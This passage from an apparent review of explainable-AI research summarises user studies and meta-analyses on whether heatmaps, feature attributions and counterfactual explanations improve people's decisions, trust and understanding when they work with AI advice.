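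| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy without AI advice was 73%, and the table shows changes from that figure. Biased advice lowered accuracy far more than standard advice raised it, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce the drop. This result is serious because one of the main reasons for explaining an AI system's advice is to help people detect bias.

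In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Sérgio Jesus and colleagues asked fraud analysts to review real online transactions. The analysts were more accurate when they saw the model's score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method than when they saw the score alone. They were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw neither a score nor an explanation. Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

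Explanations clearly helped professionals in one pair of experiments. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave experts real visual inspection tasks from manufacturing and medicine. Some received only the AI's advice, and others also saw heatmaps explaining it. Those who saw heatmaps performed better in both settings, and in manufacturing their median error rate was five times lower. Senoner and colleagues had registered their plans in advance. Both groups received the AI's advice, so the advice alone can't account for the improvement.

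A difference between the tasks may explain why heatmaps helped here but did so little for the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. When a heatmap marks a suspected scratch on a product, an inspector can look and see whether it is there. A clinician who looks at the highlighted part of a lung still has to work out which disease caused the shadow. Expertise doesn't explain the different results, since both groups were professionals.

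### How long people look at explanations

An explanation can't help someone who barely reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Most also saw highlights, a bar chart or a text showing which features had influenced the AI.

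In a study by Spillner and colleagues, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it. The 87% figure overstates how inattentive people generally were, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People typically took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

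Skimming did not seem to make people less accurate. Those who gave their final answer within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, about the same as the AI's own accuracy.

The longer explanations were more persuasive, but not reliably better at helping people reach the right answer. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the odds that they would change it were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with no explanation. The highlights contained the same information but had no significant effect. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

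### When explanations help

Researchers have proposed several accounts of why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. According to the best developed account, an explanation helps when it makes checking the advice take less effort than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may reasonably trust the AI without checking.

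Researchers asked 731 people to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the AI in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. People also over-relied less when correct answers paid more. Over-reliance therefore changes with effort and reward.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either could alone only if they let the person verify the AI's advice. A path drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can trace it and see whether it reaches the exit. Feature scores usually don't, because knowing that low income counted against a loan applicant doesn't show that she will fail to repay. Fok and Weld think an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's actual reasoning is largely irrelevant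 for this purpose. A faithful account of bad reasoning might help a developer repair the model, but the person making the decision needs to know whether the answer is right.

They classified 29 tests from earlier papers:

| Could people verify the advice? | Tests | Tests in which people with explanations beat both the AI and people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In each of the three exceptions, people given AI advice without explanations also did better than either the AI alone or people alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tests after the results were available, and whether an explanation allows verification is often a matter of degree.

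The verification account fits most of the experiments in this section. Highlighting a few words in a beer review saves little effort, because the whole review takes seconds to read. The other common tasks involve predicting whether someone will reoffend, repay a loan or pass a course, which nobody can check in advance. The account also fits the difference between the inspectors and the hospital clinicians, although neither experiment measured how easily people could check the advice.

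This account fits the results on counterfactuals less well, since counterfactuals can't verify a forecast either. But they may reveal a fault in the system. One participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' study lost confidence in the model because a counterfactual indicated that it would have given a defendant a lower risk score if he had committed more juvenile offences. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by exposing such an obvious mistake. Similarly, a loan officer could discover that the system had used an outdated income figure and correct it without knowing whether the applicant would repay.

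Other researchers argue that explanations fail because people don't think about them, so systems should force people to think, for example by making them answer before they see the advice. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced over-reliance. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also made people less willing to follow correct advice. In the exercise experiment, answering first did not reduce over-reliance. Marusich and colleagues displayed their explanations word by word and let participants answer only when the text was complete, but the explanations still didn't make people more accurate. Spending time on an explanation doesn't seem to be enough if nothing in it helps people tell good advice from bad.

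Another possibility is that explanations help only when they supply something the person lacks. The gain in skill from contrastive explanations is the best evidence for this. Ordinary explanations also contained facts about exercise, but people who read them did not do significantly better afterwards than people who had received no help. The contrastive versions focused on the consideration people were likely to have missed. In the risk-assessment experiment, participants could already see every feature the model used, so the explanations added no new information about the defendant.

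The missing information could also be reasons against the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments in which the AI gave reasons for its advice when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. People rejected good advice less often when given supporting reasons, and generally accepted bad advice less often when given opposing ones. Their decisions became more accurate in almost all the settings tested. Bansal and colleagues' similar attempt may have failed because it varied explanations according to the AI's confidence rather than the user's trust. But this method requires the system to know how much its user trusts it, and users such as loan officers are unlikely to rate their trust before every decision.

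## What the decision experiments show when pooled

An experiment with a few hundred people can easily miss an effect of one or two percentage points, or show one that is due to chance. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect more precisely than any one of them can.

Because the experiments use different tasks, researchers first convert each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD). Suppose people get 71% of decisions right with explanations and 70% without, and individual scores typically lie about 10 points from the average. The SMD is the 1-point gap divided by that spread, or 0.1. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. Researchers average the SMDs, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of average effects that fit the data. An interval that includes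 zero doesn't prove that there is no effect, because if it is wide, the effect could be substantial in either direction. If the interval is narrow, any average effect is probably small.

### Most of the benefit comes from the advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, and each person worked under only one condition.

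| Comparison | Participants | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained AI advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. If accuracy scores typically vary by 10 points, people given explained advice score about 5 points higher than people given no advice, but only about 1 point higher than people given the same advice without an explanation. If scores also follow a bell curve, a random person with explained advice would outscore a random person with no advice about 64% of the time, and would outscore a random person with unexplained advice about 53% of the time.

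An average of 0.09 could conceal large gains in some settings and large losses in others, but most of the experiments seem to have found similarly small effects, with a few exceptions. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average hardly changed (0.10), and the share of the variation between results that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. This isn't strong evidence of consistency, because removing outliers always makes results look more alike, and Haag himself concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting.

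The comparison may slightly understate the value of explanations, because in some studies the people without explanations saw how confident the AI was. That gave them some help in deciding when to follow it.

### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag also used a standard checklist for randomised trials to assess each study's risk of bias, and rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. Common problems were poor reporting of how researchers assigned people to groups and the exclusion of participants after assignment.

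The benefit of explanations over unexplained advice was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. The SMD was 0.05 in low-risk studies (not significantly different from zero), 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15) and was no longer statistically significant.

The result lost significance without the weakest studies, but the estimate moved by only 0.02. With or without those studies, the data fit anything from almost no average benefit to a small one. The risk ratings were also fairly lenient. Haag rated a study as low risk if the lack of a published plan was the only concern, because few researchers in this field register their plans in advance. Some low-risk studies may therefore have reported their results selectively.

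When explained advice was compared with no advice, the low-risk studies found a larger benefit than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), though the difference was not significant. So the evidence for this benefit doesn't depend on the weaker studies.

### Counterfactuals in the pooled results

Haag compared three types of explanation with unexplained advice:

| Type of explanation | SMD | 95% interval |
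|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples of similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but that doesn't show that they are better than counterfactuals. The differences between explanation types were not significant (p = 0.49), and the interval for counterfactuals contains the whole interval for attributions.

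With a 10-point spread in scores, the interval for counterfactuals runs from 2.6 points less accurate to 2.1 points more accurate. Counterfactuals are therefore unlikely to improve these decisions nearly as much as the advice does. But their average benefit could still be twice the 0.09 found for explanations overall, or they could do equally large harm on average.

The counterfactual group is small and mixed. Haag's appendix lists six articles that compared this group with unexplained advice, and two of them tested "anchors", rules that state which feature values are enough to keep the AI's decision the same. Haag calls anchors the logical opposite of counterfactuals. The −0.02 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of statements like "with an income of $60,000, you would have got the loan".

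The pooled figure also doesn't cover everything counterfactuals might be good for. Haag excluded 19 articles in which people did not have the explanation while they were deciding, for example because they received it afterwards to help them learn for the next case. He excluded another 15 because participants had to predict the AI's output rather than make their own decision. He also left out tasks with numerical answers, such as house prices, and experiments in which each person worked under several conditions. These exclusions made the results comparable, but they removed much of the evidence on learning. The 27 articles don't include the exercise experiment in which contrastive explanations improved people's later, unaided choices. The pooled figure also doesn't apply to loan applicants who want to know what to change, because the participants were the ones making the decisions.

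### Earlier and broader reviews

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had found similar averages across nine articles. Advice with an explanation beat no advice by 0.59 and advice without an explanation by 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30). Eight of the nine articles are also among Haag's 27, so these results do not independently confirm Haag's.

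Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect might fall in a new setting, rather than the average effect across settings. When explained advice was compared with unexplained advice, the interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74. A hospital or bank that added explanations to its system could therefore see its staff's decisions improve or get worse. The interval might be narrower with more studies, and some of the "explanations" were only confidence scores.

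*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

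That finding about explanations is weaker evidence than Haag's because it mostly compares experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and these may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The clearest difference depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

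A newer analysis by the same three researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable to explanations. AI agents searched for papers on generative AI and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. Compared with working alone, people gained more from working with AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This result deserves attention because the systems are more recent than those in most of the other reviews, but it again compares different experiments, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. On average, people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.35).

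*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, sorting the results by task instead of pooling them into one average. Some maps helped, but many made no difference or made people perform worse. Maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its output or finding its biases, than when they had to classify the image themselves.

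In studies where people classified images, any benefit from heatmaps usually appeared only when the AI was right, as one would expect if the heatmaps mainly made people more willing to agree with it. The journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), reports that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect. A developer who replaces one heatmap method with a more faithful one may therefore see little change in users' decisions.

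### More trust is not the same as better decisions

Explanations might still be worthwhile if they increased trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the text. A correlation of this size means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

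Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations improve decisions. Someone who trusts an AI system completely is as accurate as the system. Suppose a loan officer is right 75% of the time on her own. If the system is right 70% of the time, complete trust makes her 5 percentage points less accurate. If the system is right 85% of the time, she gains 10 percentage points, but the bank would get the same decisions without her. To do better than the system, the loan officer has to tell its good advice from its bad, and a general increase in trust doesn't help with that.

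An explanation should sometimes reduce trust. If it shows that a credit model relies on a meaningless account number, a sensible loan officer will trust the model less and may make better decisions as a result. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust, a user's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and recommend that designers focus on trustworthiness.

### What an explanation can add

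A small pooled effect could mean that people used good explanations badly, or that the explanations could not have helped much in those tasks. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to separate these possibilities. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how likely each outcome is given any combination of signals (the features of the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation) and always chooses the action with the best expected score.

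If the ideal reasoner already has the features and the prediction, the explanation adds nothing. Writing R for her expected score:

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't add information about the truth. An explanation method computes its output from the features and the prediction, so the reasoner could have worked out that output herself. For the same reason, even the prediction adds nothing if she has every feature the model used.

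A loan officer, unlike an ideal reasoner, may overlook the one important debt in a file of forty entries or give it too little weight. An explanation that points to the debt adds no new information about the applicant, but it makes the existing information easier to use. According to Guo and colleagues, this is how explanations can help someone who already has the file.

They define three values of an explanation:

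- **Theoretic value:** how much better the ideal reasoner does with the features than with no information about the individual case. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every kind of explanation.
- **Human-complementary value:** how much better the ideal reasoner does with the features than with only the decisions people make without an explanation. It measures the useful information that people have not yet used.
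- **Behavioural value:** how much better real people do with the explanation than without it. This is what an ordinary experiment measures.

Suppose a bank has 100 applications, and each file shows only whether the applicant has a steady job and whether their debts are high:

| Applicants | Number | Number who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job, low debts | 30 | 27 |
| Steady job, high debts | 20 | 8 |
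| No steady job, low debts | 20 | 14 |
| No steady job, high debts | 30 | 6 |

Of the applicants, 55 would repay. Without the files, the best policy is to approve everyone, which gives 55 correct decisions. With the files, the ideal reasoner approves everyone with low debts and refuses the rest, which gives 77. The theoretic value of the files is 77 − 55 = 22 additional correct decisions.

Suppose a loan officer sees the files and the AI's advice but bases her decisions only on whether the applicant has a steady job. She is right 65 times. An ideal reasoner who saw only her decisions could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 77 − 65 = 12. If explanations that mention debts raise her score to 68, their behavioural value is 3, a quarter of the possible improvement. A clearer explanation or some training might raise it further. If she had already scored 76 without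 explanations, even a perfect explanation could have added only one correct decision.

### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The other, by Bansal and colleagues, used beer and book reviews.

| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value (percentage points of accuracy) |
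|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of explanation | −2 to 0 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of explanation | 0 to +1 |

Without explanations, people were poor at spotting fake reviews. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value that was theoretically possible, so there was a lot of room for improvement. On the beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment. Researchers could apply it in a pilot study without explanations, and choose a different task or explanation if there was little to gain.

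The result for random highlighting is harder to explain this way. Highlighting random words in a review can't direct people to the useful parts, yet people gained 7 points from it, which is not clearly less than the 10 points they gained from real highlighting. The AI was far more accurate than people on this task, so anything that made its advice more persuasive would have improved their decisions. Part of the gain from the real explanations may also have come from making the advice more persuasive. An explanation with a positive behavioural value helped people, but not necessarily by making information easier to use.

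The ceilings in this analysis are also estimates. No two reviews are identical, so the researchers grouped similar ones to estimate how well an ideal reasoner could do, and the estimate depends on how they grouped them.

Guo and colleagues use their framework to dispute Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when they let people verify the advice. An explanation can also help people make better use of what they already know. For instance, a warning that the system is often wrong doesn't let a doctor verify any single recommendation, but it may prompt her to rely more on her own examination of the patient.

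### What the ideal reasoner already knows

That warning would not help the ideal reasoner, because she already knows how often the system is wrong and in which cases. The mathematical result depends on this assumption, and few real users come close to meeting it.

Suppose a loan officer thinks her bank is equally likely to have installed either of two systems. The sound one relies on debts and gives the right advice 90% of the time. The faulty one relies on account numbers and is right 50% of the time. On her own, she is right 75% of the time, so she should use her own judgement rather than follow the advice, which is right only 70% of the time on average. If an explanation shows whether the system relied on debts or account numbers, she can follow the sound system and ignore the faulty one, which makes her right (90% + 75%) / 2 = 82.5% of the time on average.

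The explanation gave her new information about the system, though not about the applicant. She could not have worked it out from the file and the advice, because she didn't know how the system turned one into the other. The ideal reasoner would have known from the start which system the bank had installed. So the mathematical result is correct, but explanations can do more than make the information in the file easier to use. People can also learn from them how the system works and when to rely on it.

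People need some relevant knowledge to benefit in this way. The loan officer had to know that account numbers don't predict repayment. Guo and colleagues point out that someone who knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the truth has no basis for judging an explanation. The explanation could help such a person only if it included direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the advice is right.

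The result also doesn't apply to people who haven't seen the features the AI used. A rejected applicant, for example, hasn't seen the bank's file on her. If an explanation reveals that the bank used an outdated address, it would tell even an ideal reasoner in her position something new.

Users can learn how a system's advice and explanations relate to the correct answer if they are told after each decision whether they were right, but most experiments don't tell them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024 and found that only ten gave any participants such feedback. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback.

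They then compared how people and AI together did against the better of the two alone:

| Condition | Effect sizes | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In experiments without explanations, feedback was not linked to better results. This pattern fits the idea that people have to learn how helpful explanations are before they can use them well. The evidence is tentative, because the positive result rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the studies compared people who received feedback with people who did not, so other differences between the experiments may explain the pattern.

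If Berger and colleagues are right, the pooled averages may underestimate how much explanations could help people who use a system for months and see the results. Learning from results is difficult in lending because a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

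## Whether standard quality measures match what people value

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compare new methods for generating counterfactuals with older ones by computed scores, such as the size of the change or the number of features it alters. These scores are a good substitute for experiments only if the explanations that score well are the ones people find useful.

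### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide tests of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program calculates a score | Recourse Bench's comparison of 27 methods |
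| Human-grounded | Usually laypeople | A simplified task | Predicting the drink-driving app's verdicts |
| Application-grounded | The intended users | Their real task, or part of it | Factory inspectors checking products with heatmaps |

The experiments with fraud analysts and hospital clinicians are also application-grounded, a level that includes studies of experts doing a shortened version of their job. Most of the others are human-grounded, including the ones on recourse, whose participants had not really applied for a loan.

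Application-grounded tests give the best evidence because they directly measure whether an explanation serves its purpose, but they also cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim think computed scores are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the score reflects something people need. They also accept computed scores for methods at an early stage, or where an experiment would be unethical. So if a researcher recommends a method because its explanations change fewer features, experiments should already have shown that people do better with fewer changes.

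The three levels don't specify what to measure. A researcher can ask real doctors whether they liked an explanation, or test whether it helped laypeople make better decisions. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 user studies and counted 30 qualities that researchers had measured. Only 19 of the studies shared an evaluation framework with another study in the review.

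### Seven computed scores and people's ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct check of the scores for counterfactuals. In the study, 167 people each rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals. The counterfactuals came from models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belonged to, and whether a patient had heart disease. Participants judged whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers also averaged them into one.

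They compared the ratings with seven computed measures:

- the number of features changed
- the distance from the original case
- the distance from real cases
- how independent the changed features are of one another
- how strongly a second model agrees with the new classification
- how much closer the altered case is to real cases in its new category than to those in any other (the "trust score")
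- how many of the model's most important features, according to SHAP, the counterfactual changes

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating. The correlation was 0.31, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

The correlations differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings, as did two other measures (−0.38 to −0.64). For weight categories, three measures correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52), including the share of important features changed. For heart disease, no measure correlated significantly. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for weight.

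The reported directions may be reversed. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the published averages seem to keep that order. If the correlations do too, a negative correlation means that people preferred counterfactuals with more changes. Either way, the measures behaved differently across datasets, so a developer couldn't know in advance whether people would prefer explanations with higher or lower scores on new data. Opposite trends can also cancel out when researchers pool the datasets, which may explain some of the near-zero overall figures.

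Combining the measures didn't help. Liedeker and colleagues trained models to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations. On average, the models did worse than giving every counterfactual the average rating. The best combination for heart disease explained about a third of the variation in satisfaction, but this was probably partly luck, since it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

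The researchers had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so they could reliably detect only large correlations, of 0.5 or more. Average ratings differed little between counterfactuals, and participants often disagreed, which limits how well any formula could predict the ratings. All the counterfactuals came from one method that already aims for closeness and realism. The scores might have looked more useful with a wider selection that included some very bad counterfactuals.

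Participants in this study rated explanations but did not have to use them. Scores that do not predict ratings might still predict how much an explanation helps. In the Alien Zoo game, for instance, the closest counterfactuals eventually led to better results than plausible ones, but not to better ratings.

### Which changes people would choose to make

One reason people disagree about counterfactuals is that they find different things hard to change. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues studied this at Pennsylvania State University using imaginary loan refusals. In a pilot study, 20 online workers each looked at 20 refused applications and, for each one, chose between two ways of getting the loan. One was closer to the application by the usual distance measure, and the other was closer by a measure that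 gave more weight to features the researchers thought were hard to change.

Participants chose the closer option by the usual distance in 63.81% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the option with fewer changes in about 69%. The researchers used only pairs on which the usual distance disagreed with the one based on their guesses about difficulty, so the 63.81% doesn't measure how often people prefer the closest counterfactual in general. It does show that those guesses predicted people's choices worse than the usual distance did. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than asked for a smaller loan.

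Choudhury and colleagues then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, participants made 25 choices, which the researchers used to estimate how hard each person found it to change each of five features. In the second, participants chose between the closest option by the usual distance and one that was closer when the features were weighted by their own estimates. They picked the personalised option 80.2% of the time.

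The interviewers also made some recommendations gradually harder until the participant refused or switched to the alternative. One person would not aim for a credit score above 780, because that would require years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises of more than 20%, which would have meant changing jobs. Participants chose exact targets about as often as rounded ones.

From these results, the researchers built a model of how people choose. It first discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the closest of the rest by that person's weights. It was reportedly right in 27 of 32 cases (84.37%). Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that this figure may be inflated because the cases came from the same interviews that inspired the model. The sample is also small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to over 90%. The 80.2% is better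 evidence, because the weights came from one interview and the choices from another. It suggests that distance is a useful measure of a counterfactual if it reflects what the individual applicant finds difficult.

Some faults in a counterfactual don't depend on personal taste. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) compared Wachter and colleagues' method with a newer one, CARE, which aims for realistic cases and won't change a person's race or gender or make them younger. Of 135 participants, 113 preferred CARE's suggestions. Overall, participants also found CARE's suggestions less surprising, more realistic and more sensible.

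Most of this advantage came from the half of participants who saw explanations of why a student would fail a course, where the older method often recommended being younger. For the other half, who saw predictions of income, it often recommended being older, which happens with time. These participants rated the two methods significantly differently only on the number and variety of suggestions. Everyone saw CARE first, and it gave five suggestions while the older method gave one, so the order and number of suggestions may explain some of the preference.

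### When people prefer a "because" statement

A counterfactual can score well on every measure and still be the wrong kind of explanation for the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling situations in automated homes and offices, and asked them to rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation for each. In one situation, the brightness was stuck at 70%. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the brightness would have been 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector.

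Participants had no clear favourite between causal and counterfactual explanations. They found the wording of causal explanations much clearer (an average rating of 4.24, against 2.94 for counterfactuals) but rated the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer causal explanations when they were in a hurry, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something and the explanation told them how. These patterns are only suggestive, because the participants were personal contacts of the researchers and the six situations differed in several ways at once, but they fit the idea that counterfactuals are most useful to people who want recourse.

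The explanations people prefer may also differ from the ones that affect them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals. People didn't consistently prefer contrastive explanations to full ones, but contrastive explanations led to more trust in the system, and the system deserved that trust. Full explanations led to less trust than no explanation. The paper suggests that some people were unimpressed by a contrast because they had never expected the foil.

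### Preference and performance

People sometimes prefer the explanation that helps them less, so relying on their stated preferences instead of computed scores can mislead researchers. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with photographs of meals. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

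In one experiment, participants predicted the AI's answer. Researchers often use this task as a substitute for testing real decisions. In the other, participants saw the AI's advice and judged the meal themselves. Every participant counted in the table saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer (183 people) | Deciding with AI advice (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
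| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct with similar plates | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
| Correct with ingredients | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. When they made their own decisions, most people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although the similar plates made them much better at catching the AI's mistakes. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have chosen the explanation that led to more over-reliance. Accuracy on the prediction task was the same for both explanations, so it would not have helped the developer spot the problem. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

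They suspect the difference comes from effort, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can judge a meal without reading the explanation. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention.

Explanations also raised the share of correct decisions in this experiment, from 68% with advice alone to 74%. But only 19 people received advice alone, and the statistical test seems to have treated each person's 24 answers as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

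### Placebo explanations

People may approve of an explanation simply because they have been given one. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, 93% agreed.

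In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used her details to calculate her needs and how certain its recommendation was. The other ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

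Typical trust ratings were similar for real and placebo explanations, and mostly higher than for no explanation. When the app recommended salad for lunch, none of the ten people without explanations chose it, compared with four of the ten in each of the other groups. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers did no statistical tests. They recommend that future experiments include a placebo group, because a comparison with no explanation can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one.

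Other experiments suggest that empty or false explanations don't always increase people's trust in an AI. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations, including random ones, never raised people's stated trust in a text classifier, and lowered it when the classifier was very accurate. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*) asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty or false explanation may increase trust only when it sounds reasonable and people have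 little reason to question it.

### The illusion of understanding

People's ratings of their own understanding are also unreliable. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave people a table of loan requests with a model's estimate of the risk of default for each one, coloured to show the SHAP scores. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 took part online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

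| When they rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

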